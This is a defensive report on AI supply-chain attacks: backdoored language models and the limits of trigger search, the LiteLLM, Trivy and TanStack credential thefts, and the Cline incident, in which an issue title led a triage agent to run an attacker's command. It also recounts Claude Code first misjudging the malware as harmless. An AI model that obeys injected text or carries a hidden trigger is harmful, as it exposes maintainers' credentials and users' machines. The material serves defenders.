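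Their alternative is to train a second, trusted model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary prompts, then compare the two models on a wider set. Ordinary prompts don't trigger the hidden behaviour, so the trusted model doesn't learn it, and the activations differ most on prompts close to the trigger. One test model quoted the villain Voldemort when a user gushed about Harry Potter. Its trigger prompts scored about 204 standard deviations above the harmless average, compared with 7 for a backdoor that required two conditions together. An auditor would read the highest-scoring prompts and guess at the trigger. This works only if the wider set includes prompts similar to the trigger, and the researchers had deliberately added a few to theirs.

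*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested other search methods on about 800 backdoored models with between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters. Three methods that build a trigger step by step never found the real one, and instead found general jailbreaks that also work on clean models. Trying candidates one at a time worked wherever the backdoor was effective, but the researchers had put the real trigger on the list of about 24,000 candidates, and a real auditor would not have that help. The paper concludes that no method reliably finds every backdoor.

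### Why a clean result is not proof

Suppose an auditor gives a model a million ordinary prompts and sees no harmful behaviour. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the rate of harmful behaviour on such prompts is below about three in a million. This result doesn't limit the rate on prompts that contain a hidden trigger, because the attacker chose a trigger that ordinary prompts don't contain. The auditor also can't test every possible trigger, because ten tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can form 10⁵⁰ sequences.

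Tests of ability are no better at revealing a backdoor. The poisoned 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues trained averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the clean one. The poisoned agents almost never issued the attacker's command without the trigger. Even when the trigger is present, a user may not see anything wrong. *SilentCall* (2026) describes backdoors that make an agent secretly use a tool without changing its reply to the user.

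A clean scan is still useful evidence. If 1% of models were poisoned and a scanner caught 88% of them without false alarms, a clean result would lower the chance that a model was poisoned from 1% to about 0.12%. This holds only for backdoors like those in the scanner's tests, and an attacker who knows how the scanner works would choose another kind.

If a scan finds a backdoor, changing the file format cannot remove it, because the harmful behaviour is part of the same numbers that make the model useful. More training may help. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that one specialised method made removal more successful even when the trigger was unknown, but that ordinary safety training is not dependable. Retraining from scratch would work only if the developer knew which documents to leave out. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend limits that apply whatever the trigger is: checking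 an agent's commands before they run, restricting its access and asking a person to approve risky actions.

### Signatures and records of origin

Developers can also try to establish where a model came from by checking its signature. To create the signature, the model's publisher calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the file changes, and signs it with a cryptographic key. A user can recalculate the hash and check that it matches the signed one. *Sentry* (2025) describes how Sigstore, a widely used signing system, ties the signature to the signer's online identity and records it in a public log. Nvidia signs all the models it publishes in its own catalogue, according to a source cited in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026).

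A valid signature shows that a model file has not changed since a particular person or organisation signed it. Checking the signature would reveal that someone had replaced a well-known company's model with a poisoned copy, but not that the model had been poisoned before the company signed it.

Other records cover more of a model's history, and each answers a different question.

| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show |
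|---|---|---|
| Signature | Who signed a file, and that it has not changed since | Whether the file was safe when signed |
| Build record, such as SLSA | Which system produced a file and from what sources | Whether the sources were free of poison |
| Bill of materials | Which models, datasets and software a product contains | Whether any of them is harmful |

These records are useful only for what they cover. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) points out that publishers often sign only the parameters, so an attacker can change the templates and settings that determine how the model behaves in use. Signing the whole release would prevent this, but publishers on open model sites rarely do so. Many people also run quantised copies, which use rounded parameters to save memory. Rounding changes the hash, so these copies cannot be checked against the original signature.

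Hashes can also protect training data. If a dataset's publisher records a hash for each web page, a developer can discard pages that have changed since. A page that was already poisoned when the publisher recorded its hash would pass the check.

The records become more useful once someone finds a problem. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) explains that a bill of materials lets a user look up which products include a component with a known flaw. A company that learned of 250 poisoned documents in a public dataset could use such records to find every model it had trained on them.

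## Stolen credentials passed from tool to tool: the LiteLLM compromise

Software packages can carry malicious code into AI projects, just as model files can. In March 2026, attackers published two malicious releases of LiteLLM, a Python package that many AI applications use to reach their models. They had stolen LiteLLM's publishing token through Trivy, a security scanner. In May, attackers, probably the same group, published malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a JavaScript project, and infected two devices at OpenAI.

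### What LiteLLM does

Each AI company has its own programming interface and API keys. LiteLLM provides a single interface to all of them, so a developer can switch models without rewriting the application. A program can load LiteLLM as a library, or a company can run it as a gateway, a server that receives requests from all the company's applications and forwards them to the AI companies.

A gateway needs a key for every AI company it forwards requests to. The machine that runs it may also hold database passwords and cloud credentials. An attacker who takes over the gateway can therefore steal keys and passwords that would otherwise be spread across many applications.

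PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) reports that LiteLLM is usually installed 15 to 20 million times a week. Many of these installations probably come from automated systems that reinstall their software for every test, so the number of users is much smaller.

### The attacks by date

Trivy is a free scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Developers often run it in their build pipelines, where it may be able to read the pipeline's credentials. Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026) attributes the attack on Trivy to a criminal group called TeamPCP, because the malware contained that name and resembled the group's earlier tools. The company acknowledges that someone else could have planted the name.

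| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late February | Attackers take a privileged token from Trivy's automated workflows on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code |
| 1 March | The Trivy team discloses the theft and replaces its credentials, but misses some |
| 19 March | The attackers publish malicious versions of Trivy and of two components that run it in build pipelines |
| 22 March | They return, publish two more malicious versions of Trivy and make some of Aqua Security's internal code public |
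| 23 March | Researchers find a similar attack on KICS, a scanner from the company Checkmarx |
| 24 March | The attackers publish two malicious releases of LiteLLM |
| 27 March | They publish two malicious releases of Telnyx, a Python package for telephone services |
| 11 May | Attackers publish 84 malicious versions of TanStack packages |

The Trivy team might have prevented the March attacks if it had revoked every stolen credential at the start of the month. Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) explains that when a team replaces credentials over several days, an attacker who still holds one working token can use it to read the new credentials as the team creates them.

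On 19 March, the attackers moved 76 of the 77 version tags on one of Trivy's components to commits containing malicious code. A commit is a fixed record of a project's code at one moment. A tag is a readable label for a commit, such as a version number, and anyone with enough access to the project can move it to a different commit. Pipelines that requested a version they had used for years therefore received the malicious code. It stole credentials before the real scan began, and the scan then finished normally, so developers saw the results they expected.

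According to Aqua Security's timeline, the Trivy team found and contained the attack about three hours after it began, but the attackers returned, which prolonged the danger. Customers who downloaded certain Trivy images from Docker's public store between 19 March and the early hours of 23 March may have had credentials stolen, according to Docker's *Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026).

LiteLLM's pipeline used Trivy for its security checks. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) describes three weaknesses in the pipeline: it did not specify which version of Trivy to use, it ran every step in the same environment, and that environment held long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM. The altered scanner could therefore read a publishing token that it did not need for scanning.

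LiteLLM's maintainers and PyPI both trace the stolen token to Trivy. The dates could suggest that the attackers went from Trivy to Checkmarx, then to LiteLLM, and FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*, published the day after the LiteLLM attack, blames a Checkmarx scanner. But the maintainers and PyPI were in a better position to know. One of the malicious releases sent its data to an address that imitated Checkmarx's, which may have caused the confusion.

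### What the malicious releases did

The attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March. Its malicious code was in the gateway, so it ran only if a program loaded that part of LiteLLM. Version 1.82.8, uploaded 13 minutes later, added a file that Python runs every time it starts. Installing this version was enough to trigger the malware, even if no program used LiteLLM (Willison, 2026, *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*).

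Both versions looked for cloud credentials, database passwords, the keys developers use to log in to servers, cryptocurrency wallets and command histories. The security company Trend Micro counted more than 50 categories of secrets. The malware encrypted what it found and sent it to the attackers.

The malware could also spread through Kubernetes, a system many companies use to run applications across a group of machines. According to FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), if the malware found a Kubernetes credential, it read all the secrets stored for the group and tried to install a backdoor on every machine in it.

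A programming mistake exposed the attack. The startup file in version 1.82.8 launched a new copy of Python to steal credentials. That copy also ran the startup file, which launched another copy, and so on. An engineer's laptop at FutureSearch, a company that makes AI research tools, had about 11,000 of these processes before it froze.

FutureSearch's *Catching the LiteLLM PyPI Attack* (2026) shows that, six minutes after version 1.82.8 of LiteLLM appeared, a code editor on the engineer's laptop fetched a plugin that depended on LiteLLM, which the engineer had not asked for. The engineer forced a restart at 11:09, two minutes after the malware started installing a backdoor, and found only an empty file where the backdoor should have been.

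The engineer then investigated with Claude Code, which at first concluded that the processes were harmless and suggested that a fault in its own tools had caused them. The engineer kept asking, and by 11:40 Claude Code had found the malicious file. At 11:58 the engineer downloaded a fresh copy from PyPI to an isolated environment, confirmed that it contained the same file, and reported it. FutureSearch published a warning four minutes later.

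FutureSearch argues that AI tools now let developers without security training raise the alarm much faster. The engineer's log supports this, as it shows less than an hour between the laptop freezing and the public warning. But someone less sceptical might have accepted the first explanation and gone back to work. The detection also owed much to the malware's bug. FutureSearch added version 1.82.7, which did not have the startup file, to the warning only at 12:30.

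The attackers apparently tried to slow the response. Hundreds of automated accounts filled the public GitHub discussion of the attack with useless comments, and someone closed the discussion from the project owner's account. FutureSearch cites an analysis by the researcher Rami McCarthy, who found a 76% overlap between these accounts and those that had disrupted discussion of the Trivy attack.

### How long the releases were available

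LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious releases were available for about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's follow-up gives 46 minutes and counts 46,996 downloads in that time. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads.

PyPI's figure is the most reliable, because its staff carried out the quarantine. FutureSearch's log rules out the shorter figures, since the engineer could still download the malware at 11:58, 79 minutes after the first upload. PyPI received its first report at that same 79-minute mark, which matches the time of the engineer's email, and quarantined LiteLLM at about 13:11. The maintainers warn anyone who installed LiteLLM before 16:00, but that is the time by which they and PyPI had deleted the two versions.

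A company that relied on the 40-minute figure and searched only those 40 minutes of its logs would have missed almost three quarters of the period in which it could have installed the malware.

The 119,000 downloads may represent fewer victims, because one pipeline can download the same package many times and version 1.82.7 did nothing unless a program loaded the gateway. But even a small fraction of that number would give the attackers many credentials. Vanderlee and Carrera (2026), in *Batten Down Your Packages*, report that TeamPCP sold stolen credentials or worked with ransomware and extortion groups. Their colleagues at Google also saw TeamPCP try to move from compromised AI software into victims' wider networks.

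### TanStack and OpenAI

TanStack, a collection of free JavaScript libraries for building web applications, had already adopted a defence that LiteLLM lacked. Its build pipeline obtained a short-lived token whenever it needed to publish, instead of storing a permanent one.

According to TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026), the attackers first proposed a change to the project's code, as any GitHub user can. An automated job built the proposed code to measure its size, which ran the attackers' program. The job had no permission to publish anything, but it could save files in a cache of reusable files that the release pipeline also used. The attackers then edited their proposal so that it appeared to change nothing, and closed it.

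Nearly eight hours later, a maintainer accepted an unrelated fix. The release pipeline started, loaded the altered files from the cache and ran the attackers' program. The program took a publishing token from the build machine's memory and used it immediately. Between 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, the attackers published 84 malicious versions, two for each of 42 packages.

An outside researcher posted a detailed analysis about 20 minutes later, according to the postmortem's summary. The postmortem's timeline puts the post at about 19:50, which is 24 minutes after the last upload and 30 after the first. TanStack had no alarm of its own for unexpected releases. The maintainers also credit luck, because the malware broke the project's tests, which made it easier to notice. They think a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

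The malicious versions were detected early, but people could still install them for hours longer because npm does not let publishers delete a package that other packages depend on. For most of these versions, TanStack's maintainers could only mark them as unsafe and ask npm's staff to remove them. The malware also searched for other packages that each victim maintained and published infected versions of those, so every infected maintainer could spread the attack further.

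The TanStack attack's link to TeamPCP is less certain than the Trivy attack's. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026) reports that the security company Socket suspects the group. In both attacks the malware read secrets from a build machine's memory, but this is weak evidence of a link, because the TanStack attackers had copied their script from an attack in March 2025. Vanderlee and Carrera date TeamPCP's campaign from February to May and describe the same kind of workflow flaw, which fits Socket's suspicion.

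OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware infected two OpenAI employees' devices and stole a limited number of credentials from the internal code repositories those employees could open. The company found no evidence that the attackers had reached customer data or changed its software.

The repositories also contained signing certificates, which operating systems use to check that an application comes from OpenAI. Someone with a stolen certificate could try to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI found no sign of this but replaced its certificates for Windows, macOS, iOS and Android. It did not revoke the old Mac certificate at once because that could have blocked genuine copies of its applications. Mac users had until 12 June to update, and in the meantime OpenAI arranged for Apple's systems to block new software signed with the old certificate.

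After an attack in March on the JavaScript library axios, OpenAI had begun configuring its computers to refuse newly published packages. This was a suitable defence, but the two infected devices had not yet received the new settings.

### The arithmetic of many dependencies

An application's dependencies have dependencies of their own, and one malicious package among them can be enough to infect a machine. If each of n packages has the same yearly chance p of compromise, independently of the others, then:

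chance of at least one compromise in a year = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 0.01%, the chance is about 3% for 300 packages and 26% for 3,000. Halving the number of packages roughly halves the risk, which is a good reason not to add a package for something a few lines of code could do.

FutureSearch's log shows that when the engineer's code editor fetched the small plugin that used LiteLLM, it installed 77 packages. At the same invented rate, the yearly chance of at least one compromise among them would be about 0.8%. That figure covers only one plugin and leaves out the tools that the developers of those 77 packages use in their own pipelines.

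Those tools are the reason the independence assumption fails. LiteLLM's users did not need to have installed Trivy to lose their credentials through it. Suppose the developers of each of the 300 packages use ten build tools. Each tool also has a 0.01% yearly chance of compromise, and an attacker who controls a tool obtains the publishing token of any package built with it half the time. The result depends on whether the packages share their tools:

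| Build tools | Chance of at least one malicious package in a year | Packages an attacker can expect to control through one compromised tool |
|---|---|---|
| None considered | 3.0% | Not applicable |
| Ten separate tools for each package | 16.5% | 0.5 |
| The same ten tools for all 300 packages | 3.1% | 150 |

Separate tools give an attacker many more ways to reach the application. Sharing tools hardly raises the chance of a successful attack, but it makes such an attack far larger. If compromises were independent, the chance of at least two of the 300 packages being compromised in the same year would be about 0.04%.

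Real projects are somewhere between these two cases, and TeamPCP's malware created new links between projects by collecting whatever credentials it found. After 19 March, a yearly average was no longer a useful guide for any project that had run the altered Trivy, because the project's developers had to assume that the attackers already had their credentials.

### Pinned versions and delayed updates

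The six defences below work at different points. The table shows how each one applies to the two token thefts and to the installation of the malicious packages.

| Defence | Theft of LiteLLM's token through Trivy | Theft of TanStack's token | Installation of the malicious packages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned versions | Stops it, if the pin identifies the exact code | No effect | Stops it |
| Delayed updates | Probably stops it | No effect | Stops it, if someone finds the malware during the delay |
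| Short-lived publishing tokens | Leave little time to use a stolen token | Already in use | No effect |
| Attestations | No effect | No effect | Could expose the LiteLLM releases but not the TanStack ones |
| Isolated builds | Stop it | Stop it, if the cache is isolated too | Limit what the malware can steal |
| Registry scanning | No effect | No effect | Stops only later installations |

A developer pins a dependency by allowing only one version of it. A lock file does this for every package in a project and should also record each file's hash, so that the installer rejects an altered copy. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the gateway, used pinned dependencies and did not contain the malicious releases. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations at the time were unpinned and took the newest version.

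FutureSearch had pinned LiteLLM to an older version in its main project, but the editor plugin had no such limit. Likewise, when a developer publishes a library, its lock file protects only the developer's own builds, and people who install the library can get any version its published requirements allow. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depended directly on LiteLLM, and 2,054 of them (88%) allowed the malicious releases. Most of these set a minimum version and no maximum.

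A pin also has to identify the code itself. Pipelines that pinned Trivy's component to a version tag still ran the malware, because the attackers had altered the tags. Pinning to the commit would have protected them. GitHub's "Immutable" badge didn't help, since it appeared next to those tags.

An attacker with a stolen token might also add a malicious file to an old release that people have already pinned. Vanderlee and Carrera cite LiteLLM as an example, but its maintainers found malware only in the two new versions, and the previous 20 releases were clean. Since July 2026, PyPI has refused new files for releases more than 14 days old.

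Pinned software still needs updates, and each update could bring in a malicious release. Developers can reduce this risk by setting their installer to ignore recent releases, such as those from the last three days. PyPI quarantined LiteLLM in about two and a half hours and Telnyx in less than four, and npm removed the malicious versions of axios within three hours. A three-day delay would have avoided all these releases. It might not have helped with Trivy's moved tags, because the attackers had copied the dates of the original commits.

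The main drawback is that the delay also holds back fixes for known flaws. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that update dependencies automatically, skip the delay for security updates by default. Vanderlee and Carrera add that some old installers ignore the setting without warning, so a company may think it has a protection that it lacks.

Delaying installation works only if someone else examines the package in the meantime. The LiteLLM attack was discovered because a victim installed the release within minutes and their laptop froze. If everyone had waited three days, discovery would have depended on researchers who inspect new packages. One such researcher did find the TanStack malware, so attacks can still be detected when users delay, but detection depends more on a small group of people.

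### Publishing tokens and attestations

LiteLLM's stolen token was long-lived, so the attackers could use it whenever they liked. PyPI's alternative, Trusted Publishers, lets a project register its build pipeline in advance and gives that pipeline a short-lived token to publish releases. Both LiteLLM and Telnyx adopted it after the attacks.

Trusted Publishers would have made the LiteLLM attack harder, because the attackers would have had to publish from inside the pipeline. FutureSearch wrote in March that it would have prevented the attack, but seven weeks later the TanStack attackers published 84 packages from inside a pipeline. A token that expires in minutes is of little use to someone who wants to sell it the following week, but a program already running on the build machine has enough time to publish with it.

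TanStack's maintainers also point out that nobody has to approve individual releases. PyPI recommends adding an approval step. A maintainer who received an unexpected request to publish might have stopped the attack, though the step would not help if people approved requests out of habit.

An attestation is a signed record of how a package was built, including the pipeline and source code. The LiteLLM attackers uploaded their releases directly to PyPI, so they could not have produced a genuine attestation from the project's pipeline. Users who required one would have rejected both releases. But LiteLLM did not yet use Trusted Publishers, so a missing attestation would not have looked unusual. A simpler warning sign was that neither version had a matching release on GitHub. A program that compared PyPI with GitHub could have detected this within minutes.

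TanStack's attestations made malicious releases look trustworthy. GitHub Advisory Database's *Malware in @tanstack/* packages exfiltrates cloud credentials, GitHub tokens, and SSH keys* (2026) confirms that the attackers published under the project's genuine identity. Runtime Verification's *What the TanStack npm compromise tells us about software trust* (2026) notes that the releases were signed and had attestations of their origin. The attestations were accurate, because the malware did come from TanStack's pipeline, but as with signed model files, a valid signature does not mean that the contents are safe.

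A check on which pipeline step published each release could still have flagged the packages, because the malware published them during the tests and the official publishing step never ran. TanStack is considering such a check.

### Isolated builds and registry scanning

LiteLLM could have stopped Trivy from reading its publishing token by running the scanner in a separate environment. LiteLLM now runs unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing separately, so a compromised tool used for one can't read the credentials for another. Even with this separation, the altered Trivy could have stolen whatever the scanning environment contained.

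TanStack's maintainers had tried to isolate the job that ran outsiders' code by giving it read-only permissions, but they did not realise that those permissions did not cover the cache. An isolated build therefore needs separate storage as well as separate credentials. After the attack, the maintainers emptied the caches of all their projects and restructured the job.

Isolation also helps the people who install packages. If a build machine holds only the credentials for its current task, malware has less to steal. A company can restrict which outside addresses the machine may contact, but attackers have prepared for this. If the Trivy malware could not reach its own server, it tried to upload the stolen data to a new public repository in the victim's GitHub account. A rule that allowed connections to GitHub would have let this through. The TanStack malware used the file-sharing network of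 an encrypted messaging service, so defenders had no attacker-run server to block.

Registry scanning looks for malware in packages after their developers publish them. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day and relies partly on outside security researchers to scan them. New projects are the easier case because a company can avoid unknown packages, but LiteLLM and Telnyx were established packages that many people trusted.

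PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from users, and its staff took 72 minutes to act after the first one. For Telnyx, reports from trusted researchers triggered an automatic quarantine 117 minutes after the first report, longer than the staff took for LiteLLM. Waiting for several reports may, however, prevent one mistaken researcher from blocking a popular package. At LiteLLM's average download rate during the attack, each hour of delay meant about 47,000 more downloads of the malicious versions.

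Installers can also make a malicious package less dangerous when scanning misses it. The TanStack malware relied on a script that npm ran automatically during installation. Since July 2026, npm's new version has blocked such scripts unless the developer allows them. Blocking install scripts would not have stopped LiteLLM 1.82.8, whose malicious file ran when Python started.

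## Coding agents as a way into software projects: the Cline compromise

The TanStack attackers ran their program on a build machine by proposing a change to the project's code. Three months earlier, an attacker could have reached the release process of Cline, an open-source coding assistant, by writing the title of a bug report. Developers add Cline to a code editor or run it from the command line, and it had recently passed 5 million installations.

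### An agent that read bug reports

Users of a GitHub project report bugs and request features by opening "issues" on its public page. On 21 December 2025, Cline's maintainers began using Claude to sort the project's issues. Whenever anyone with a GitHub account opened an issue, an automated job inserted its title into a prompt and started Claude as an agent that could edit files, search the web and run commands.

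The maintainers had restricted the job so that it could read the project's code and reply to issues but not change the code. Rizwan (2026) explains in *Post-mortem*, Cline's own account of the incident, that they had overlooked a cache the job shared with a more privileged one, the same weakness as at TanStack. The more privileged job published a test version of Cline every night and held the credentials to do so. An outsider who got the agent to run a command could alter files in the cache, and the nightly job would then run the outsider's code with access to those credentials.

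Adnan Khan's *Clinejection* (2026) adds that the nightly credentials could also publish the main version. The two stores for editor extensions issue tokens to a publisher rather than for a single extension, and Cline used the same npm package for the nightly and main versions of its command-line tool.

Khan, a security researcher, found the weakness in late December and reported it privately on 1 January. Over the next five weeks Khan tried three more times to reach the company and received only a ticket number. Khan published the findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the job within 30 minutes.

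### What Khan demonstrated and what is known about the release

Khan tested only the first step of the attack, in a copy of Cline's repository. The issue title presented a command as something Claude had to run before it could continue sorting issues, and Claude ran it in every attempt. The model was Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest to hijack in the 464-participant contest. But an attacker who targets a public project can copy its settings and experiment in private until a title works.

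| Step | What Khan established | What is known about the real attack |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text makes the agent run a command | Worked in every attempt on a copy of the repository | No published record identifies an issue that did this |
| The command alters the shared cache | Inferred from Cline's settings and from Khan's work on other projects | Nightly jobs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of cache tampering |
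| The nightly job exposes the credentials | Inferred from Cline's settings | On 10 February, an anonymous sender claimed to have working credentials |
| Someone publishes a release | Not attempted | Someone used Cline's npm token on 17 February |

The Hacker News concludes that the attacker followed the route Khan described, but also reports that nobody knows who the attacker was. The evidence for that route is good but circumstantial. The failed jobs showed a known sign of Cacheract, a tool Khan had published to demonstrate cache attacks, so somebody had probably altered the cache before the public disclosure. The timing also fits, because Cline removed the agent within half an hour of the disclosure and stopped using caches in its publishing jobs the same day. Anyone who learned of the flaw from the disclosure had very little time to steal a token this way. But Khan could not tell whether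 the intruder had come in through the issue-sorting agent, although he thought it was the most obvious path. A prompt injection probably led to the February release, but nobody has shown that it did.

The stolen token still worked on 17 February because Cline's maintainers had deleted the wrong npm token after the disclosure. They then checked a management page, which showed no active tokens because it did not list the stolen one. When Khan forwarded the anonymous message, Cline replied that it had revoked everything. Six days later, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used the stolen token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line tool.

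The new version differed from the previous one only in its version number and an added script that installed OpenClaw, a popular autonomous agent that people run on their own computers. Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. By then, developers and automated systems had downloaded the compromised version, 2.3.0, about 4,000 times, according to the security company StepSecurity, as cited by The Hacker News. A researcher at Endor Labs judged the impact low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the script did not start its background service. The attacker could just as easily have used the token to distribute credential-stealing malware like that in LiteLLM. Cline had already replaced the tokens for its editor extensions, so the attacker could not use those to reach users whose extensions updated automatically.

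Cline has since removed the issue-sorting agent and plans to give any successor read-only access and no ability to run commands. It no longer uses caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials, and it has replaced its permanent npm token with short-lived ones. It also now tests that revoked credentials have stopped working. Rizwan writes that letting a model run commands while it reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", meaning the ability to run commands on the machine.

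### Plugin4Shell

Agents also take in outside material through plugins, add-ons that can contain instructions, programs and connections to other services. Red Hat (2026) warns that Claude Code's plugins run with all the user's permissions and that the user consents only once, at installation. A marketplace can make this safer by reviewing one version of a plugin and pinning the plugin to that version. In September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed that four leading coding agents did not enforce these pins.

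According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI all requested the reviewed version but never confirmed that they had received it. Git, the system that stores a project's versions, can mistake a label for a version's identifier if the two look the same. Whoever controlled a plugin's repository could exploit this kind of confusion to supply different code while the plugin still appeared to be pinned to the reviewed version. Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes a one-line fix that compares the downloaded version with the pinned one and stops if they differ.

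Help Net Security's *Zero-click RCE vulnerability hit four major AI coding agents, two remain unpatched* explains that when a marketplace approved an update to an installed plugin, the agent would fetch the attacker's code instead. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default, so the user did not have to do anything.

The attacker did need to control a plugin's repository, either by writing a popular plugin or by taking over someone else's. AIR had already shown that the first was feasible, with a malicious skill (a set of instructions for an agent) that spread to more than 26,000 agents. For three of the four agents, the repository also had to be on a site that permits misleading labels, such as Bitbucket or a privately run server. GitHub blocks these labels, but Gemini CLI had a variant of the flaw that GitHub's rule does not stop.

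AIR told all four companies in June.

| Agent | Company's response | State when last checked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic confirmed a fix on 17 June | Fixed in version 2.1.179 |
| Codex | OpenAI added a check of the downloaded version, which AIR verified on 12 August | Fixed in version 0.146.0 |
| GitHub Copilot | GitHub replied that its site blocks the misleading labels | No fix found by 27 September |
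| Gemini CLI | Google confirmed on 4 August that it would retire the product without a fix | Remains vulnerable |

The dates and the last check come from Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026). According to IlSoftware.it's *Plugin4Shell, falla zero-click negli agenti AI*, AIR replied to GitHub that Copilot also accepts plugins from other sites. Copilot users can therefore avoid the published attack by installing plugins only from GitHub. Gemini CLI users have no such workaround, and Google advises them to move to its newer agent, Antigravity. Antigravity has no pinning system to bypass, but its users still need a way to keep a plugin at its reviewed version.

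A company could easily have missed the fixes. The release notes for the corrected version of Claude Code do not mention the flaw, and Digital Matters found no entry for it in the public catalogue of software flaws. Anyone who uses those two sources to decide which updates are urgent would have had no reason to install the corrected version quickly.

### The tampered Claude Code extension

In October 2026, an attacker altered Anthropic's official Claude Code extension, which lets developers use the agent inside a code editor. Cursor, an AI code editor owned by SpaceX, distributed the altered extension on 29 October from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time. The company estimates that it affected at most 5,000 users, according to The Hacker News' *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (2026).

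The attacker had inserted 66 lines of code before the extension's own code, which still worked. The added code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, without anyone having to trick Claude. It tried to give the attacker remote access through SSH, a standard way to control a computer remotely, by adding the attacker's key to the list of keys allowed to log in. It also sent the attacker details such as the user's email address and the names of up to 40 settings that looked like credentials, but not their values.

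On most Macs and Windows machines, the attacker could not have logged in, because turning on the SSH service required administrator rights that the extension lacked. A Mac whose owner had already turned on remote login was still exposed. Uninstalling the extension did not fully remove the malware, which had installed separate scripts that kept running.

Early reports disagreed about where the extension had come from. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* reports that the security company Phorion, which found it, named Open VSX, a public store run by the Eclipse Foundation. Cursor named its own extension marketplace, and the other evidence supports Cursor:

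- Cursor shut down its marketplace, replaced its access keys and rebuilt the service, and its notice reports no sign that the official distribution was affected.
- Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026), which examined registry records, also places the extension in Cursor's marketplace.
- Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold Security, disputed the reports that the Open VSX version was compromised too.
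- Microsoft found no malicious version in its own extension store or on npm, and Anthropic told Microsoft that its systems had not been breached, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026).

The confusion is understandable, because Microsoft does not let rival editors use its store and Cursor relies on Open VSX for many extensions. It is less clear how the attacker got the altered version into Cursor's marketplace. According to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, estensione falsa su Cursor installava backdoor SSH*, Cursor did not explain it.

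### Invented package names

Language models sometimes invent plausible package names, which attackers can exploit without compromising an existing package. Installing a package that doesn't exist normally fails with an error, but anyone can register an unused name on npm or PyPI. An attacker who registers an invented name can then run code on the machine of anyone whose model invents the same name and whose agent installs the package.

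*We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen et al., USENIX Security 2025) tested 16 models by having them write 576,000 code samples. Of the packages the models suggested, 19.7% did not exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The study also reran some of the prompts that had produced invented names ten more times, and 43% of the names came back every time. An attacker can therefore prompt the same models and register the names that recur.

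Those models are now several generations old, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. *Importing Phantoms* (Krishna et al., 2025) found that models that scored higher on a standard programming test tended to invent fewer packages, which suggests that today's models do it less often. But the risk also depends on the number of installations. If agents made a million installation attempts and one in 10,000 used an invented name, attackers would still have 100 chances.

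A package name invented by one model can also end up in written instructions that newer models follow, even if they might not have invented the name themselves. In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of Aikido Security reported that instruction files for coding agents referred to an npm package called react-codeshift, which did not exist. The name appears to combine those of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. Developers had copied the files into 237 GitHub repositories. Eriksen registered the name before an attacker could.

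Code editors have made a similar mistake with no model involved. *A single inherited config file put millions of developers at risk*, by the security company Koi, reports that Cursor, Windsurf, Google Antigravity and Trae recommended extensions that did not exist in Open VSX, because the editors had inherited a list written for Microsoft's store. Koi registered the missing names. A placeholder for one of the extensions was installed more than 500 times, according to Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks*, so evidently many developers install what their editor recommends.

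### Permissions, sandboxes and approval

The principle of least permission is to give an agent only the access its task requires. Cline's agent had to read and reply to issues, which does not require running commands. If it had been unable to run them, a malicious issue title could have caused little worse than a wrong label or an embarrassing reply. The principle is harder to apply to agents that write software, because they have to edit files, install packages and run tests. *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security* (Monperrus, 2026) points out that coding agents are productive because they can do these things without a person at each step.

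Developers can give a coding agent more freedom inside a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. If the sandbox contains only the current project and permits connections to only a few sites, a hijacked agent cannot read login keys stored elsewhere on the machine. It can still damage the project or add harmful code that somebody later runs outside the sandbox. Cline's agent ran on a temporary machine that GitHub discarded after each job, but this did not help because the cache persisted.

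A sandbox also protects only against what runs inside it. Rapid7 reports that Cursor, before version 3.0.0, had a flaw that could let it run commands from a project's settings file without asking the user. A malicious project might have used this to escape the sandbox. CraftedSignal lists a similar problem in several coding agents, which automatically ran commands from a project's Git settings outside any sandbox.

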